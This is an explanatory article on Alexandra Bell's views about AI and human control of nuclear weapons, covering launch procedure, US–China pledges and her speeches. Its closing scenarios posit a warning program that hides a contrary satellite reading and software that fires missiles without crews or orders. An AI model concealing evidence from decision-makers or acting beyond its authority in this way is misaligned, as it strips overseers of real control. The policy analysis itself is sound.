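# Alexandra Bell on artificial intelligence and human control of nuclear weapons

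## Who Alexandra Bell is and how a nuclear launch decision is made

Alexandra Bell is an American nuclear policy specialist and former diplomat. Since February 2025 she has been president and chief executive of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which sets the Doomsday Clock. She spent the previous fifteen years working on arms control, mostly at the US State Department. Her views on artificial intelligence (AI) and nuclear weapons carry some weight because in her last government job she led American talks on nuclear risk with the other major nuclear powers, when those governments were starting to promise that people would stay in control of the weapons.

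### Bell's career and the Bulletin

Bell worked at the State Department from 2010 to 2017, according to *Alexandra Bell*, her author page on the law and security website Just Security. The Bulletin announced her appointment on 3 February 2025, the same day as her New York Times interview with Katrina Miller, *It’s 89 Seconds Until Doomsday and Her First Day on the Job* (2025). Miller writes that Bell's early work included helping to secure ratification of New START, a treaty that reduced US and Russian long-range nuclear forces. The treaty expired in February 2026, according to *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), a brief by the Congressional Research Service, the nonpartisan research staff of Congress.

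From 2017 to 2021, Bell was the senior policy director of two linked Washington groups that campaign for fewer nuclear weapons, the Council for a Livable World and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. These dates come from her biography in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Decision Time* (2026), the page for an event on AI in nuclear command. She returned to the State Department in 2021 as a deputy assistant secretary responsible for nuclear affairs. She managed two offices, one for strategic stability and deterrence and one for multilateral and nuclear affairs, according to Drupal's *Alexandra Bell, President & CEO of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2026), a conference notice.

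In the last two years of the Biden administration, she also led the US delegation to the P5 process. The process is a series of talks on nuclear matters among the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, the five countries that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognizes as nuclear-weapon states. Miller pointed out that when Bell left government, it was the only forum in which the United States, Russia and China discussed reducing nuclear risk.

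Her biographies list no post in nuclear operations or computing. Her experience is therefore much more relevant to what governments will agree to than to how a machine-learning model behaves in a warning center. Between 2021 and January 2025, she presented the position of the United States to other governments, and she may not have shared it in every detail. Since then she has spoken as the head of a nonprofit.

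Bell now runs the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and oversees the management of its Doomsday Clock, but she does not set the time. Albert Einstein, J. Robert Oppenheimer and University of Chicago scientists who had worked on the first atomic bombs founded the Bulletin in 1945. Two years later it created the Clock, on which midnight stands for global catastrophe. The Bulletin's Science and Security Board sets the time every year in consultation with a Board of Sponsors (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025). The board moved the Clock to 89 seconds to midnight in January 2025, before Bell started the job, and to 85 seconds a year later, the closest ever (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *2026 Doomsday Clock Statement*, 2026).

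### The steps of a launch decision

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, networks, procedures and people through which leaders learn of an attack, decide how to respond, and send orders to nuclear forces. The American version has about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). It must meet the competing demands that the weapons always work when the president orders their use and never work without that order. Peter Hays (2026) calls this the "always/never rule" in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists.

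Cold War planners built the system to handle a surprise attack, which still strains it most. Bell told Miller that an intercontinental missile launched from the United States or Russia can reach anywhere in the world in about 33 minutes. Everything that follows has to happen within that time if the president wants to respond before the warheads land.

**Warning.** American satellites with infrared sensors detect the heat of a large rocket's plume almost at once, and ground stations pass the data to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) in Nebraska, and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Mackenzie Knight-Boyle's *All the King's Weapons* (2025), the fullest recent public account of the procedure, puts the first radar detection of an intercontinental missile at roughly ten minutes after launch. This delay matters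 because the warning system relies on two independent sources that use different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) calls "dual phenomenology". A president under pressure could still decide before the radar data arrive.

**Assessment.** Teams at NORAD and STRATCOM judge how likely it is that the attack is real and report to their commanders. This leads to what is essentially a conference call. Robert Kehler, a retired general who once commanded STRATCOM, told Knight-Boyle that advisers join first, then more senior people, and the president only if necessary. In a massive surprise attack, the officers in charge would probably bring the president in immediately. Adding people gradually has stopped at least one false alarm. In a 1979 case that Hays cites, a training tape produced signs of a Soviet attack at NORAD,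 and officers convened a threat assessment conference but did not move to the next level, a missile attack conference.

**Advice.** The STRATCOM commander would probably brief the president on the options, and the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would add their views if asked. Any of them might be out of reach. A military aide who follows the president everywhere carries the "football", a briefcase holding communications equipment and a book of prepared strike plans. The plans are presented so simply that one former aide compared the book to a "Denny's breakfast menu". STRATCOM can also draw up a new plan during a crisis, but only a small one at short notice, because lawyers have to review it. The president can also choose to do nothing until the missiles land.

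Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. According to a Congressional Research Service (CRS) brief on launch authority, the president needs nobody's agreement, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. General Mark Milley, when he was chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress that he was in the "chain of communication", not the chain of command. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but CRS expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

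**Transmission.** The president proves his identity with a code from a card called the "biscuit". This code does not unlock the weapons. The Pentagon command center then turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, containing the chosen plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the weapons. Knight-Boyle estimates that this could take one minute.

**Execution.** Launch crews compare the codes in the message with codes in their own safes. Five two-person crews control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and each crew "votes" to launch by turning its keys together. Two votes are enough, so the missiles would launch even if the other three crews (six of the ten officers) refused. They could launch two minutes after the order arrives, while submarines need about fifteen minutes to launch theirs. Nobody can recall either kind of missile after launch, but bombers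 can turn back.

Of Bell's 33 minutes, the radar takes roughly ten and sending and carrying out the order takes about three, which leaves about twenty. In that time, people have to judge the warning, find the president, explain the situation and get a decision, and the command centers have to survive throughout. Missiles from submarines near the American coast might arrive in half the time. According to the Congressional Research Service, some analysts think the president would have less than ten minutes to decide.

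Submarines at sea would probably survive a first strike, so the president could wait and retaliate later. This pressure to decide quickly comes largely from a policy of keeping the option to fire the land-based missiles before an attack destroys them. Critics want to give up that option because a false alarm could start a war. Its defenders answer that a president can always choose to wait, and that having both options strengthens deterrence.

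An American president may also order the first use of nuclear weapons, with no attack under way, and the order would go through the same chain. But officers would have time to ask why, and Kehler told Knight-Boyle that he would have done so. Arguments for using AI to save minutes are much weaker in this case.

### Where AI could enter

Nuclear warning has been partly automated since the 1950s, when American air defense computers processed radar data. By the 1970s, warning satellites used automatic recognition to pick missile plumes out of the background. Today's machine learning could do far more, at nearly every step. The uses described below come mostly from Hays's study. Decision support means software that gathers, filters or interprets information, or suggests options, for a person who decides. Launch authority is the power to order the use of the weapons.

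| Step | What AI could do | Type of role |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Combine satellite and radar data; tell missiles from space debris or solar reflections | Decision support |
| Assessment | Flag anomalies; rank reports for commanders | Decision support |
| Advice | Simulate an adversary's reactions; help adapt strike plans | Decision support |
| Decision | Choose whether to strike | Launch authority |
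| Transmission | Route messages around jamming; check that an order is genuine | Technical support, provided the software cannot originate an order |
| Execution | Monitor the condition of missiles; in the extreme case, fire them without a crew | Technical support in the first case; removal of the last human check in the second |

It is unclear how much of this is under way. Hays found no explicit US policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intends to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems. But six months earlier, in March 2025, General Anthony Cotton, then the STRATCOM commander, told the Senate that his command would use AI to speed up human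 decisions. He also spoke of opportunities to move toward adopting it in "the nuclear systems architecture". Cotton added that AI would remain subordinate to human authority, but his testimony still seems to show an intention to use it somewhere in the system, if not at the point of launch.

The case for decision support is mostly about time. Hays argues that if software made the warning data clearer, more people could confer for longer before the president had to choose. Software can speed up the interpretation of a radar signal, but it cannot bring a distant missile within radar range any sooner, so people would still have to wait for a second, independent source.

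Keeping AI out of launch authority does not remove the danger. Hays lists among the highest risks both a machine that launches by itself and crisis advice that people treat as authoritative because they are short of time. The underlying problem with such advice is automation bias, the tendency of people to trust a machine's output over other evidence or their own judgment. A president with eight minutes left and a high-confidence assessment on the screen keeps all of his legal authority but may have less real choice.

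Discussions of how to keep people in charge mainly use two phrases. With a "human in the loop," a weapon system cannot act unless a person selects and authorizes the action. For example, the missiles stay in their silos unless the missile crews, or a backup crew in the air, turn their keys. With a "human on the loop," the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The US Navy's Phalanx gun works this way in its automatic mode, finding, tracking and firing at incoming missiles while a sailor supervises.

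The Pentagon adopted its definition of "in the loop" in 2012 for weapons that engage specific targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The definition suits a launch crew but not a warning center, where software helps people assess what is happening and doesn't engage targets. Yet the United States has promised since 2022 to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing" the president's decision as well as to executing it, and the Trump administration repeated the promise in May 2026. Congress wrote a narrower rule into law for 2025, requiring "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decision and adding more generally that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards.

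The Arms Control Association found that the nuclear powers have no agreed definition of how AI tools may be used in nuclear operations and no active talks on how to put the principle of human control into practice. This may not matter much for a launch crew, since everyone can see what turning a key involves, but it matters a good deal for an officer who receives a software-generated threat assessment, has no time to check it, and passes it to superiors.

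## What Bell has argued about AI and nuclear weapons

Bell made her fullest published argument about AI and nuclear weapons in a short speech in Geneva on 25 July 2024, six months before the Biden administration ended. She spoke at a discussion that the German Foreign Office and the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, hosted alongside an NPT meeting. The discussion was about a report that proposed a checklist and guardrails for new technologies in nuclear decision-making. The State Department published her text as *Remarks at NPT PrepCom Side Event on Technological Complexity and Nuclear Reduction* (2024). Bell said "we" almost throughout, meaning the United States, so the speech is better evidence of American policy than of her own views.

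### The Geneva speech

In the speech, Bell first said that "emerging and disruptive technologies", a diplomatic label that covers AI among other things, could make relations between nuclear powers more stable if governments developed and used them responsibly. She gave two examples: better information for decision-makers, and new techniques for checking that countries are keeping to arms control agreements. She then named two dangers, miscalculation and escalation, but did not explain how AI would cause either.

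Bell argued that joint statements and commitments can give governments some assurance about how other countries are adopting a technology. Her model was a commitment that the United States, Britain and France made in a paper for the 2022 NPT review conference. They promised to keep people involved in, and in control of, every action "critical to informing and executing" their decisions about using nuclear weapons. Bell called it essential to draw "this clear red line" for AI and automation, and said Washington had encouraged China and Russia to do the same.

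The three-power promise covers everything from warning and assessment to turning the launch keys. The United States made a separate promise in the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, quoted by the Washington think tank CNAS (2023), to keep a human in the loop for the president's decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use. The three-power wording does not separately mention ending a nuclear exchange, which also depends on good information and on orders getting through.

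A red line should be easy to recognize, but the word "informing" makes this one unclear. Presumably no one reviewed everything that the automatic warning satellites of the 1970s discarded. If that kind of filtering is "critical", the United States crossed the line decades before drawing it. The intended reading must be that it is not critical, but then the line depends heavily on who decides what is, and Bell did not say who that would be.

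The same difficulty affects her own example of a benefit, because AI that gives leaders better information would be working in the area that the promise covers. The two positions are compatible as long as people remain in charge of the assessment and the software only helps them make it, but the speech includes no test for telling when that help has become control.

Bell also wanted the P5 process to do more. She repeated four proposals that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had made in 2023:

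- crisis communication channels among the five capitals
- a formal system, covering all five countries, for giving notice of missile launches
- openness about nuclear policy, doctrine and budgets
- a human in the loop for the command and control of nuclear weapons

She admitted that the five governments had not reached consensus on moving forward with these proposals. She did not say in Geneva who had objected to what, but four months later she told a Washington audience that Russia had rejected the proposal on AI.

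In July 2024 the red line applied only to the three governments that had set it, which are allies and have little reason to fear one another's weapons. The countries whose assurances mattered most to Washington had not given any. Bell also said the three allies' responsible behavior stood in "striking contrast" to that of the other nuclear-weapon states. That may have appealed to countries without nuclear weapons, but it was an odd way to persuade Moscow and Beijing.

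Bell then cited the Failsafe review as a step a country can take by itself. Congress had directed the secretary of defense to conduct this independent study of the safety, security and reliability of US nuclear weapons and related systems. Bell said that Congress had recognized the challenges that new technologies posed. She expected the review to guide spending and policy aimed at preventing unauthorized or inadvertent use of the weapons, and to strengthen safeguards that the United States could adopt alone or with its rivals.

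The review is a sensible complement to the pledge because reviewers with the right clearances can examine the actual systems, and Russia cannot veto their work. But a review of secret systems reassures other countries only if the US government tells them something about the results. Bell called it a "landmark study" but reported no findings, so she based her case for it on its purpose.

### Why she thought such agreements were worth having

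In her Geneva speech, Bell largely assumed that agreements between rivals make nuclear war less likely. She gave her reasons on 20 November 2024, at a conference on deterrence at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, which published the transcript as *Report Launch* (2024). She was still in office and took her theme from the Nuclear Posture Review, so she was again presenting the government's position. But she argued it at much greater length than in Geneva, and many of her listeners worked on deterrence and might have suspected that arms control interferes with it.

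Bell argued that arms control helps deterrence in four ways. It can limit the forces that an adversary might use. New START kept American and Russian long-range forces roughly equal, which made Moscow less likely to see an advantage in attacking. Agreements can also single out weapons that reward whoever shoots first, such as a silo-based missile with several warheads, which its owner may use early for fear of losing it to a surprise attack. Even an agreement that an adversary breaks has some value, in her view, because the violation exposes the adversary's intentions and may give the defender more time to prepare.

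Bell also argued that arms control can save money. Defenders of the current program to replace American nuclear weapons often call it affordable because it costs about half as much, in relative terms, as earlier rounds. Bell pointed out that the 1980s program was so expensive largely because the arsenal was bigger. If both countries built back up to 1980s levels, they might end up with the same balance at a much higher price. The money would almost certainly come out of conventional forces, and she thought a nuclear war would most likely grow out of a conventional one.

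Bell's argument that bears most directly on AI is about inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict worsens through misreading or accident though neither side intended it. Deterrence uses the threat of retaliation to dissuade an adversary who is considering an attack. It does little to stop a government that wrongly believes it is already under attack. Bell's example was a routine missile test. The United States tests its missiles partly to convince others that they work, and it would defeat the purpose if an adversary mistook a test for an attack and fired back.

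She listed several measures against this. Countries can announce launches in advance, set up crisis channels to explain what they are doing, and keep their missiles aimed at the open ocean so that one launched by accident falls into the water. They can also talk regularly about doctrine. She thought they badly needed to do this because the five NPT nuclear powers, she said, would give five different definitions of deterrence.

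Finally, arms control helps maintain support for the NPT. Countries without nuclear weapons see the treaty as a bargain in which they give up the bomb while the nuclear powers work toward disarmament. If Washington visibly keeps its side, other countries are more likely to help when a government breaks the rules. Bell also argued that new nuclear powers, such as a nuclear-armed Ukraine, would complicate American deterrence.

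Bell did not mention AI in these prepared remarks, so applying them to it is an inference. The most natural inference is that faulty warning software is another way a test could be mistaken for an attack. If so, the older measures on her list would help here too. Officers who know that Russia has announced a test for that morning have a reason to doubt a program that classifies the launch as an attack, and a president with a working line to Moscow can ask about it. Governments can take both measures without agreeing on what "human in the loop" means or revealing anything about their software. On this reasoning, the launch notices and crisis channels that Sullivan proposed could do at least as much to prevent an AI-related accident as the promise of human control that came with them.

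Human control is also harder to check. Bell argued that openness lets rivals learn over time what each other's routine behavior looks like. They can do this with missiles because missiles are visible. At the same event, she said she had told Chinese officials that she could see their new silos in commercial satellite images and knew "they're not windmills". No satellite image can show whether a person or a program sorts the warning data inside a command bunker. She said several times that she meant "verifiable" arms control, but the sentence she quoted in Geneva contains no means of verification.

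In response to audience questions, Bell welcomed the Biden–Xi affirmation, then four days old, and said that new technologies would require something closer to three-dimensional chess than the Cold War had. Her most distinctive answer was about disinformation. She worried that governments would no longer be able to agree on basic facts, because anyone could dismiss a damaging picture as a deepfake, a realistic fake made with AI. She mentioned the Open Skies Treaty, which the United States had left, as a possible model. Its members flew over one another's territory and took photographs under agreed rules, so nobody could plausibly claim that the pictures were forged.

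False evidence is a different problem from a machine that launches missiles, and in some ways a harder one, because a government can keep people in charge of every step and still go wrong if the evidence misleads them. Bell called for academic research into forensics and attribution (working out where something came from), and said that as a diplomat she had "no idea" what the technical solutions would be.

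### Her statements as head of the Bulletin

Since February 2025 Bell has been free to give her own opinions, but in her interviews and articles she has said less about AI than she did in office. In the interview with Miller she mentioned it once, saying that nuclear experts would not find the solutions alone and had to talk to experts in AI, quantum technology, biotechnology and climate change, because the risks overlap.

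Later that year, she went slightly further in *Raising Awareness and Building Community is Key to Reducing Nuclear Threat*, an interview with Ploughshares, a nuclear policy organization where she once worked. She said the arrival of AI was a change in the security environment that could be used "both for good and bad", the same view she had presented in Geneva, but without the examples. She also said she personally believed that nuclear weapons are the most dangerous threat because of the speed and scale of the destruction, though nobody should ignore the others. In both interviews she treated AI mainly as one of several things connected to the nuclear threat, not as a comparable threat in its own right.

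Neither interviewer asked about AI in nuclear command, and Bell did not bring up the red line. She clearly kept much of her thinking from the State Department, so her silence is not evidence that she had changed her mind. At CSIS she had warned against hoping for "a single, elegant solution" to the problems with Russia and China, and three months later she told Miller that there were no quick fixes. At CSIS she had wanted to bring new people into the discussion of disinformation, and now she wanted AI experts to join the discussion of nuclear risk. She also reused a line about being informed by the past but not shackled to it.

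Bell has changed whom she asks to act and whom she is willing to criticize. In Geneva she addressed other governments and praised her own. In the Ploughshares interview she wanted ordinary people to learn about nuclear risk and demand action from their leaders, and observed that politicians had not had to answer questions about it. In December 2025 she criticized the Trump administration's new National Security Strategy for almost entirely ignoring existential risks. In an article quoted by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), she wrote that a world in which every country pursued only its own narrow interests was "the quickest way to make sure the Doomsday Clock strikes midnight". A serving American official could hardly have published that, but it reflects the same preference for cooperation that she had defended at CSIS as a matter of national interest.

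The Bulletin publishes a good deal about AI, so her colleagues' views can easily be mistaken for Bell's. The magazine's interest in the subject long predates her appointment. In *The recent past and foreseeable future of the Bulletin* (2025), a conversation with a former executive director, editor in chief John Mecklin recalls deciding around 2006 that AI was going to be "a major deal" and says the Bulletin was covering its ethics fairly early in his time there. He also mentions a year-long AI project with major funding from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology. Bell does not take part in the conversation.

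That conversation opened the Bulletin's 80th anniversary issue. In her own contribution, "Eighty years and 89 seconds", Bell argued that every nuclear challenge was trending in the wrong direction (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025). Héloïse Fayet, a French specialist in deterrence, wrote the issue's article on AI and nuclear crises. She argued that the danger now lies less in the number of weapons than in how leaders and societies misperceive events through their information systems (quoted in Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). Bell had said something similar about deepfakes in 2024.

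AI was among the major factors when the Science and Security Board moved the Doomsday Clock to 85 seconds to midnight in January 2026, and the board called for international guidelines on its use. Bell's statement in the press release, which the Indian disarmament group CNDP India republished, did not mention AI or the guidelines. She said that catastrophic risks were rising, that cooperation was declining and that people everywhere had to demand swift action from their leaders. Another of her comments on the announcement, in Country & Town House's *85 Seconds To Midnight*, was only about nuclear risk. She said that nothing in 2025 had "trended in the right direction".

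The board's proposal is also broader than the one Bell made in Geneva. Its guidelines on the use of AI could cover chatbots, biology or conventional weapons, while her red line concerns only nuclear decisions. She may well support both. As chief executive, she presents the board's conclusions to the public, but that doesn't mean she wrote its recommendations.

Bell returned to the subject on 19 February 2026 as one of four speakers at "Decision Time: AI and our Nuclear Arsenal", an online event that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists held with the Outrider Foundation. The organizers treated AI in nuclear command as a real possibility, calling it "a natural consideration" wherever people must make high-stakes decisions from large amounts of data. The questions the Bulletin lists for the event included how anyone could build confidence in machine learning inside systems that have long depended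 on human judgment, what guardrails to keep, and where countries might agree.

Paul Lushenko is an Army lieutenant colonel who teaches at the US Army War College, and Leah Walker runs a research group on security risks at Berkeley. The fourth speaker, the Mexican diplomat Eduardo Alcibiades Sánchez Kiesslich, had helped to write a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 2025. In government, Bell had worked on this question mainly with the other four NPT nuclear powers. Here she discussed it with a diplomat from Mexico, which has no nuclear weapons and had taken the matter to the whole United Nations. She had said in Geneva that such countries had a stake in reducing nuclear risk and could help to reduce it.

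Bell's 2024 speech left open which uses of AI are acceptable before a decision reaches the president. The event's questions came close to this issue, but they were the organizers' questions and are not evidence of which guardrails Bell would choose.

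## The 2024 Biden–Xi affirmation and Bell's response

By the time Bell spoke in Geneva, American officials had already been trying to get China to promise human control of nuclear weapons too. The idea was quite new even in Washington. Chris McGuire, who proposed it at the White House in 2021, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a podcast interview, that Pentagon officials thought it "weird" and asked why anyone would hand nuclear decisions to AI. He thinks the commitment got into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review partly because those officials were more worried about other things. Pranay Vaddi, formerly the senior arms control official on the National Security Council, says in the same interview that the United States then worked for a couple of years to get a similar statement from Beijing.

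### From Woodside to Lima

An early attempt failed in November 2023, when Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California. Press reports had predicted a pledge on AI and nuclear warheads. According to Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*, the two sides did not even set up formal talks on the subject, and Sullivan continued discussing it with Wang Yi, China's chief foreign affairs official. Lawfare suggests that Beijing may have seen little to gain, since Washington had already made the promise on its own and was offering nothing new in return. The Chinese may also have trusted the idea less because a rival had proposed it.

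Like China, the United States was reluctant. That same month, it removed the nuclear promise from its political declaration on military AI, a set of nonbinding principles that it wanted other governments to endorse. Bonnie Jenkins, then an under secretary of state, said that the subject needed much more discussion and that Washington did not want it to become a "stumbling block".

In 2024 the United States pressed China and Russia, including through the P5 process, but by July neither had agreed. Another opportunity came in September at a summit on military AI in Seoul, which nearly 100 countries attended. Its closing document, the "Blueprint for Action", repeated the three-power commitment almost word for word. China attended but did not sign, and its embassy in Seoul did not immediately explain why, according to AFP's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons*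 (2024). The organizers had not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine. The Arms Control Association notes that Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons but is outside the NPT, endorsed the document.

Two months later, on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* presents the American account alongside the Chinese foreign ministry's. The Chinese account has the same wording in English, except that the presidents "stressed" the need.

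The American account also says that both leaders wanted to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner", but the Chinese account leaves this out. A Reuters summary in the Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News 11/19/24* (2024) quotes both American sentences and reports that the Chinese government "echoed this point", which is true only of the sentence about nuclear weapons.

Both governments put the sentence about nuclear weapons in a paragraph about AI, so its purpose is clear enough, but the sentence itself doesn't mention AI and would rule out any automatic launch device, however simple. The leaders signed nothing, and each government published its own summary. Vaddi says he "wouldn't call it an agreement", though he thinks getting the same sentence into both summaries counts as a win in arms control diplomacy with China.

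Sullivan was more enthusiastic, and did call it an agreement. He told reporters in Lima that reducing nuclear risk had to "start somewhere" and that human control was a good basic principle to build on, according to the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). He did not believe that anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons to AI, but he worried about the long-term risk that two countries with large nuclear arsenals and advanced AI would be unable to agree on almost anything in either field. On this view, the fact that China had agreed to something mattered as much as the content of the agreement.

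A reporter asked what had changed since China's refusal in Seoul. Sullivan said that was a question for Beijing, and added only that the United States now had an agreement it had not had at Woodside. When another reporter asked whether he had any assurance that Donald Trump, who would take office in two months, would carry out the agreement, Sullivan said, "No, obviously not."

China may have declined the Seoul document in September because its nuclear wording covered actions that inform and execute a nuclear decision, which the wording China accepted in November did not. But the Seoul document also covered much more than nuclear weapons, and Beijing may have preferred dealing directly with an American president to joining a text from a conference that Britain and the Netherlands had helped to host.

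### What Bell said four days later

Bell brought up the affirmation at the CSIS conference on 20 November, when an audience member asked whether arms control with Russia was possible without China. She called China's promise "a necessary commitment and a stabilizing commitment". She seemed at least as interested in China having "stepped out in front of the Russians", who had rejected the idea in the P5 process. She thought this showed the Chinese might be ready to discuss how new technologies affect nuclear stability, while the Russians were not.

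Bell had just described another encouraging sign. China had notified the United States that autumn before testing an intercontinental missile over the Pacific, its first such test in decades. Bell thought the Chinese military had realized that people would notice the launch and did not want anyone to misread it, and so already accepted the principle behind launch notices. Richard Johnson, a Pentagon official on the same panel, said Washington had also notified China before a test of its own, but each side had done so only once, and he wanted a regular arrangement. Bell treated the affirmation, like the launch notice, as a small step that might make the next one easier.

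However, she described it rather loosely. She said China had agreed to something that the United States, Britain and France "have already said", that AI would not make the determining choice "in terms of launch authority". That describes the Lima sentence fairly, but the three allies had promised more. In Geneva, Bell's red line had also covered informing and executing the decision, and at CSIS she did not mention that China had accepted only part of it. She was answering off the cuff, and few serving officials would dwell on the gaps in a four-day-old diplomatic success. Still, a listener could easily have concluded that China had joined the three-power commitment, which it had not.

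The Lima affirmation also fell well short of the rest of what Bell had asked for in Geneva. Russia had promised nothing, and the five governments had not agreed on launch notices or crisis channels. Bell didn't claim otherwise. Later in the discussion she complained that governments finish arms control agreements, "put them up on a shelf" and congratulate themselves, when they ought to maintain and update them. She was speaking generally, but her criticism applies particularly well to the Lima affirmation, which was a single sentence with no procedure for following it up.

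When asked what the Trump administration would change, Bell said she expected different tactics but the same goals, because any administration would want crisis communication and launch notices. She does not appear to have commented on the affirmation in print since leaving government.

### How the texts handle a false warning

The difference between the two promises is clearest when a machine is wrong and a person gives the order. Suppose an American warning program mistakes sunlight reflected from high clouds for the plumes of 40 missiles and reports an attack with 97 percent confidence. Before radar can check the report, officers bring in the president, who hears the figure, fears losing the land-based missiles, and orders a launch. The crews launch the missiles before radar shows that there was no attack, and the missiles can't be called back.

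Under the Lima text, the United States has kept its word, because the president heard the warning, could have waited, and chose to fire. Being misled by a machine arguably does not remove the president's control, since a president who acts on a human analyst's mistake has still made the decision. If "control" required accurate information, the promise would cover much more than either government probably meant.

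The 2022 text covers "all actions critical to informing and executing" the decision, and identifying the missiles was surely critical here. So the result depends on what the officers did with the alert before passing it on. The table first varies what they did, then what happens after the order.

| What happens | Lima affirmation | 2022 three-power commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Officers examine the satellite data themselves and wrongly agree with the program | Kept | Kept |
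| Officers pass on the 97 percent figure with no time or means to check it | Kept | Probably broken |
| The program hides a second satellite's contrary reading, and no one sees it | Kept | Broken |
| The president gives the order, and software then chooses targets and fires without crews | Probably kept | Broken |
| The program fires without any order | Broken | Broken |

In the first case, a nuclear war starts even though everyone keeps both promises. Human control gives people a chance to catch the machine's mistake, but they may make the same mistake.

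The second case is the hardest to judge. The three allies promised human "control and involvement", and the officers were plainly involved, but they were hardly in control of an assessment they could only forward. A government could defend itself by saying that the officers were free to express doubts, and the text does not specify how much time or information they must have.

The fourth case is more plausible than it sounds. Vaddi imagines a conflict some 30 years from now in which a president approves a general plan, and autonomous weapons already in the region find and strike their targets without further approval. No American nuclear delivery system works this way today. The Lima sentence refers to "the decision" in the singular, so a single order from the president might be enough to satisfy it. McGuire goes further and expects that once nuclear weapons are flying, AI might also make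 later decisions to use them, though never the first. The Lima sentence is unclear about whether it covers only the first decision.

The 2022 wording is also odd, because it promises human control over what comes before and after the decision but never quite says that a person must make the decision itself. The drafters presumably thought that "sovereign decisions" could only be human ones. The Lima affirmation states outright that the decision must be human.

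McGuire says it is "profoundly wrong" to summarize US policy as no AI in NC3, and he expects AI to be of great benefit in early warning and detection. In his view, the decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with the president, which is close to what China accepted in Lima and to how Bell described it at CSIS.

### Promises and talks since Lima

Other nuclear-armed states have since made promises, mostly in looser language. In December 2024 Russia told the United Nations that it regarded human control over weapons that use AI as an important constraint and that the human decision-maker bears responsibility for using force. It also objected to putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law does not define them. Russia may have rejected the P5 proposal for a similar reason, though Bell did not say why it did.

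China's November 2025 white paper on arms control called for humans to take "the ultimate responsibility" and for human control of "all relevant weapons systems", to prevent unauthorized actions. This covers more than nuclear weapons, but it would not help much in the example of the false warning, because the president takes full responsibility and the launch is authorized. India's February 2026 promise that decisions on nuclear weapons "will remain under human control" would not help either.

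The UN General Assembly addressed the warning stage more directly in the Mexican-led resolution of 2025. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the resolution's title refers to the "possible risks" of integrating AI into the command, control and communication systems of nuclear weapons. Those systems include the sensors and officers in the example, which the Lima sentence leaves out. But resolutions of this kind are recommendations, and states that rely on nuclear weapons can ignore them.

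The five NPT powers had another chance to reach an agreement at the treaty's 2026 review conference. In its national report, the Trump administration promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for "informing and executing the President's decisions" to start or end nuclear use. The American promise had survived the change of government, as Bell had expected, though Sullivan could not guarantee it would. The new wording no longer limits the promise to "critical" actions, but the drafters were probably just shortening the old sentence.

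Russia reported that human involvement and judgment play "a decisive role" in the field of nuclear weapons, under strict oversight by its top leaders. That is more than it had been willing to say jointly with the other four, but human judgment does not prevent a president from acting on a false alarm. France referred to the 2022 commitment. The conference ended without consensus on an outcome document, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), so these remained separate national statements.

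When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. China's account also included the statement that "AI must be kept under human control". Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, sees a similarity to the Lima affirmation but points out that the new arrangements include no verification or enforcement. Neither government mentions nuclear weapons in the passages on AI that she quotes.

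At that summit, the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). This may be more useful in a nuclear crisis and is closer to what Bell had wanted from a crisis channel, although the Chinese statement gave few details.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said they had agreed that humans should "always be involved" in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This covers far more weapons than the Lima affirmation did, but involvement is a weaker requirement than control, because an officer who forwards an alert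 without checking it is still involved.

Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi for a meeting the same day. The meeting produced general language on nuclear risks but no detailed arms control agreement, according to EconoTimes' *Trump’s Asia Summit Yields Broad Pledges but No Arms-Control Deal* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, with tariff cuts and a trade truce still to settle.

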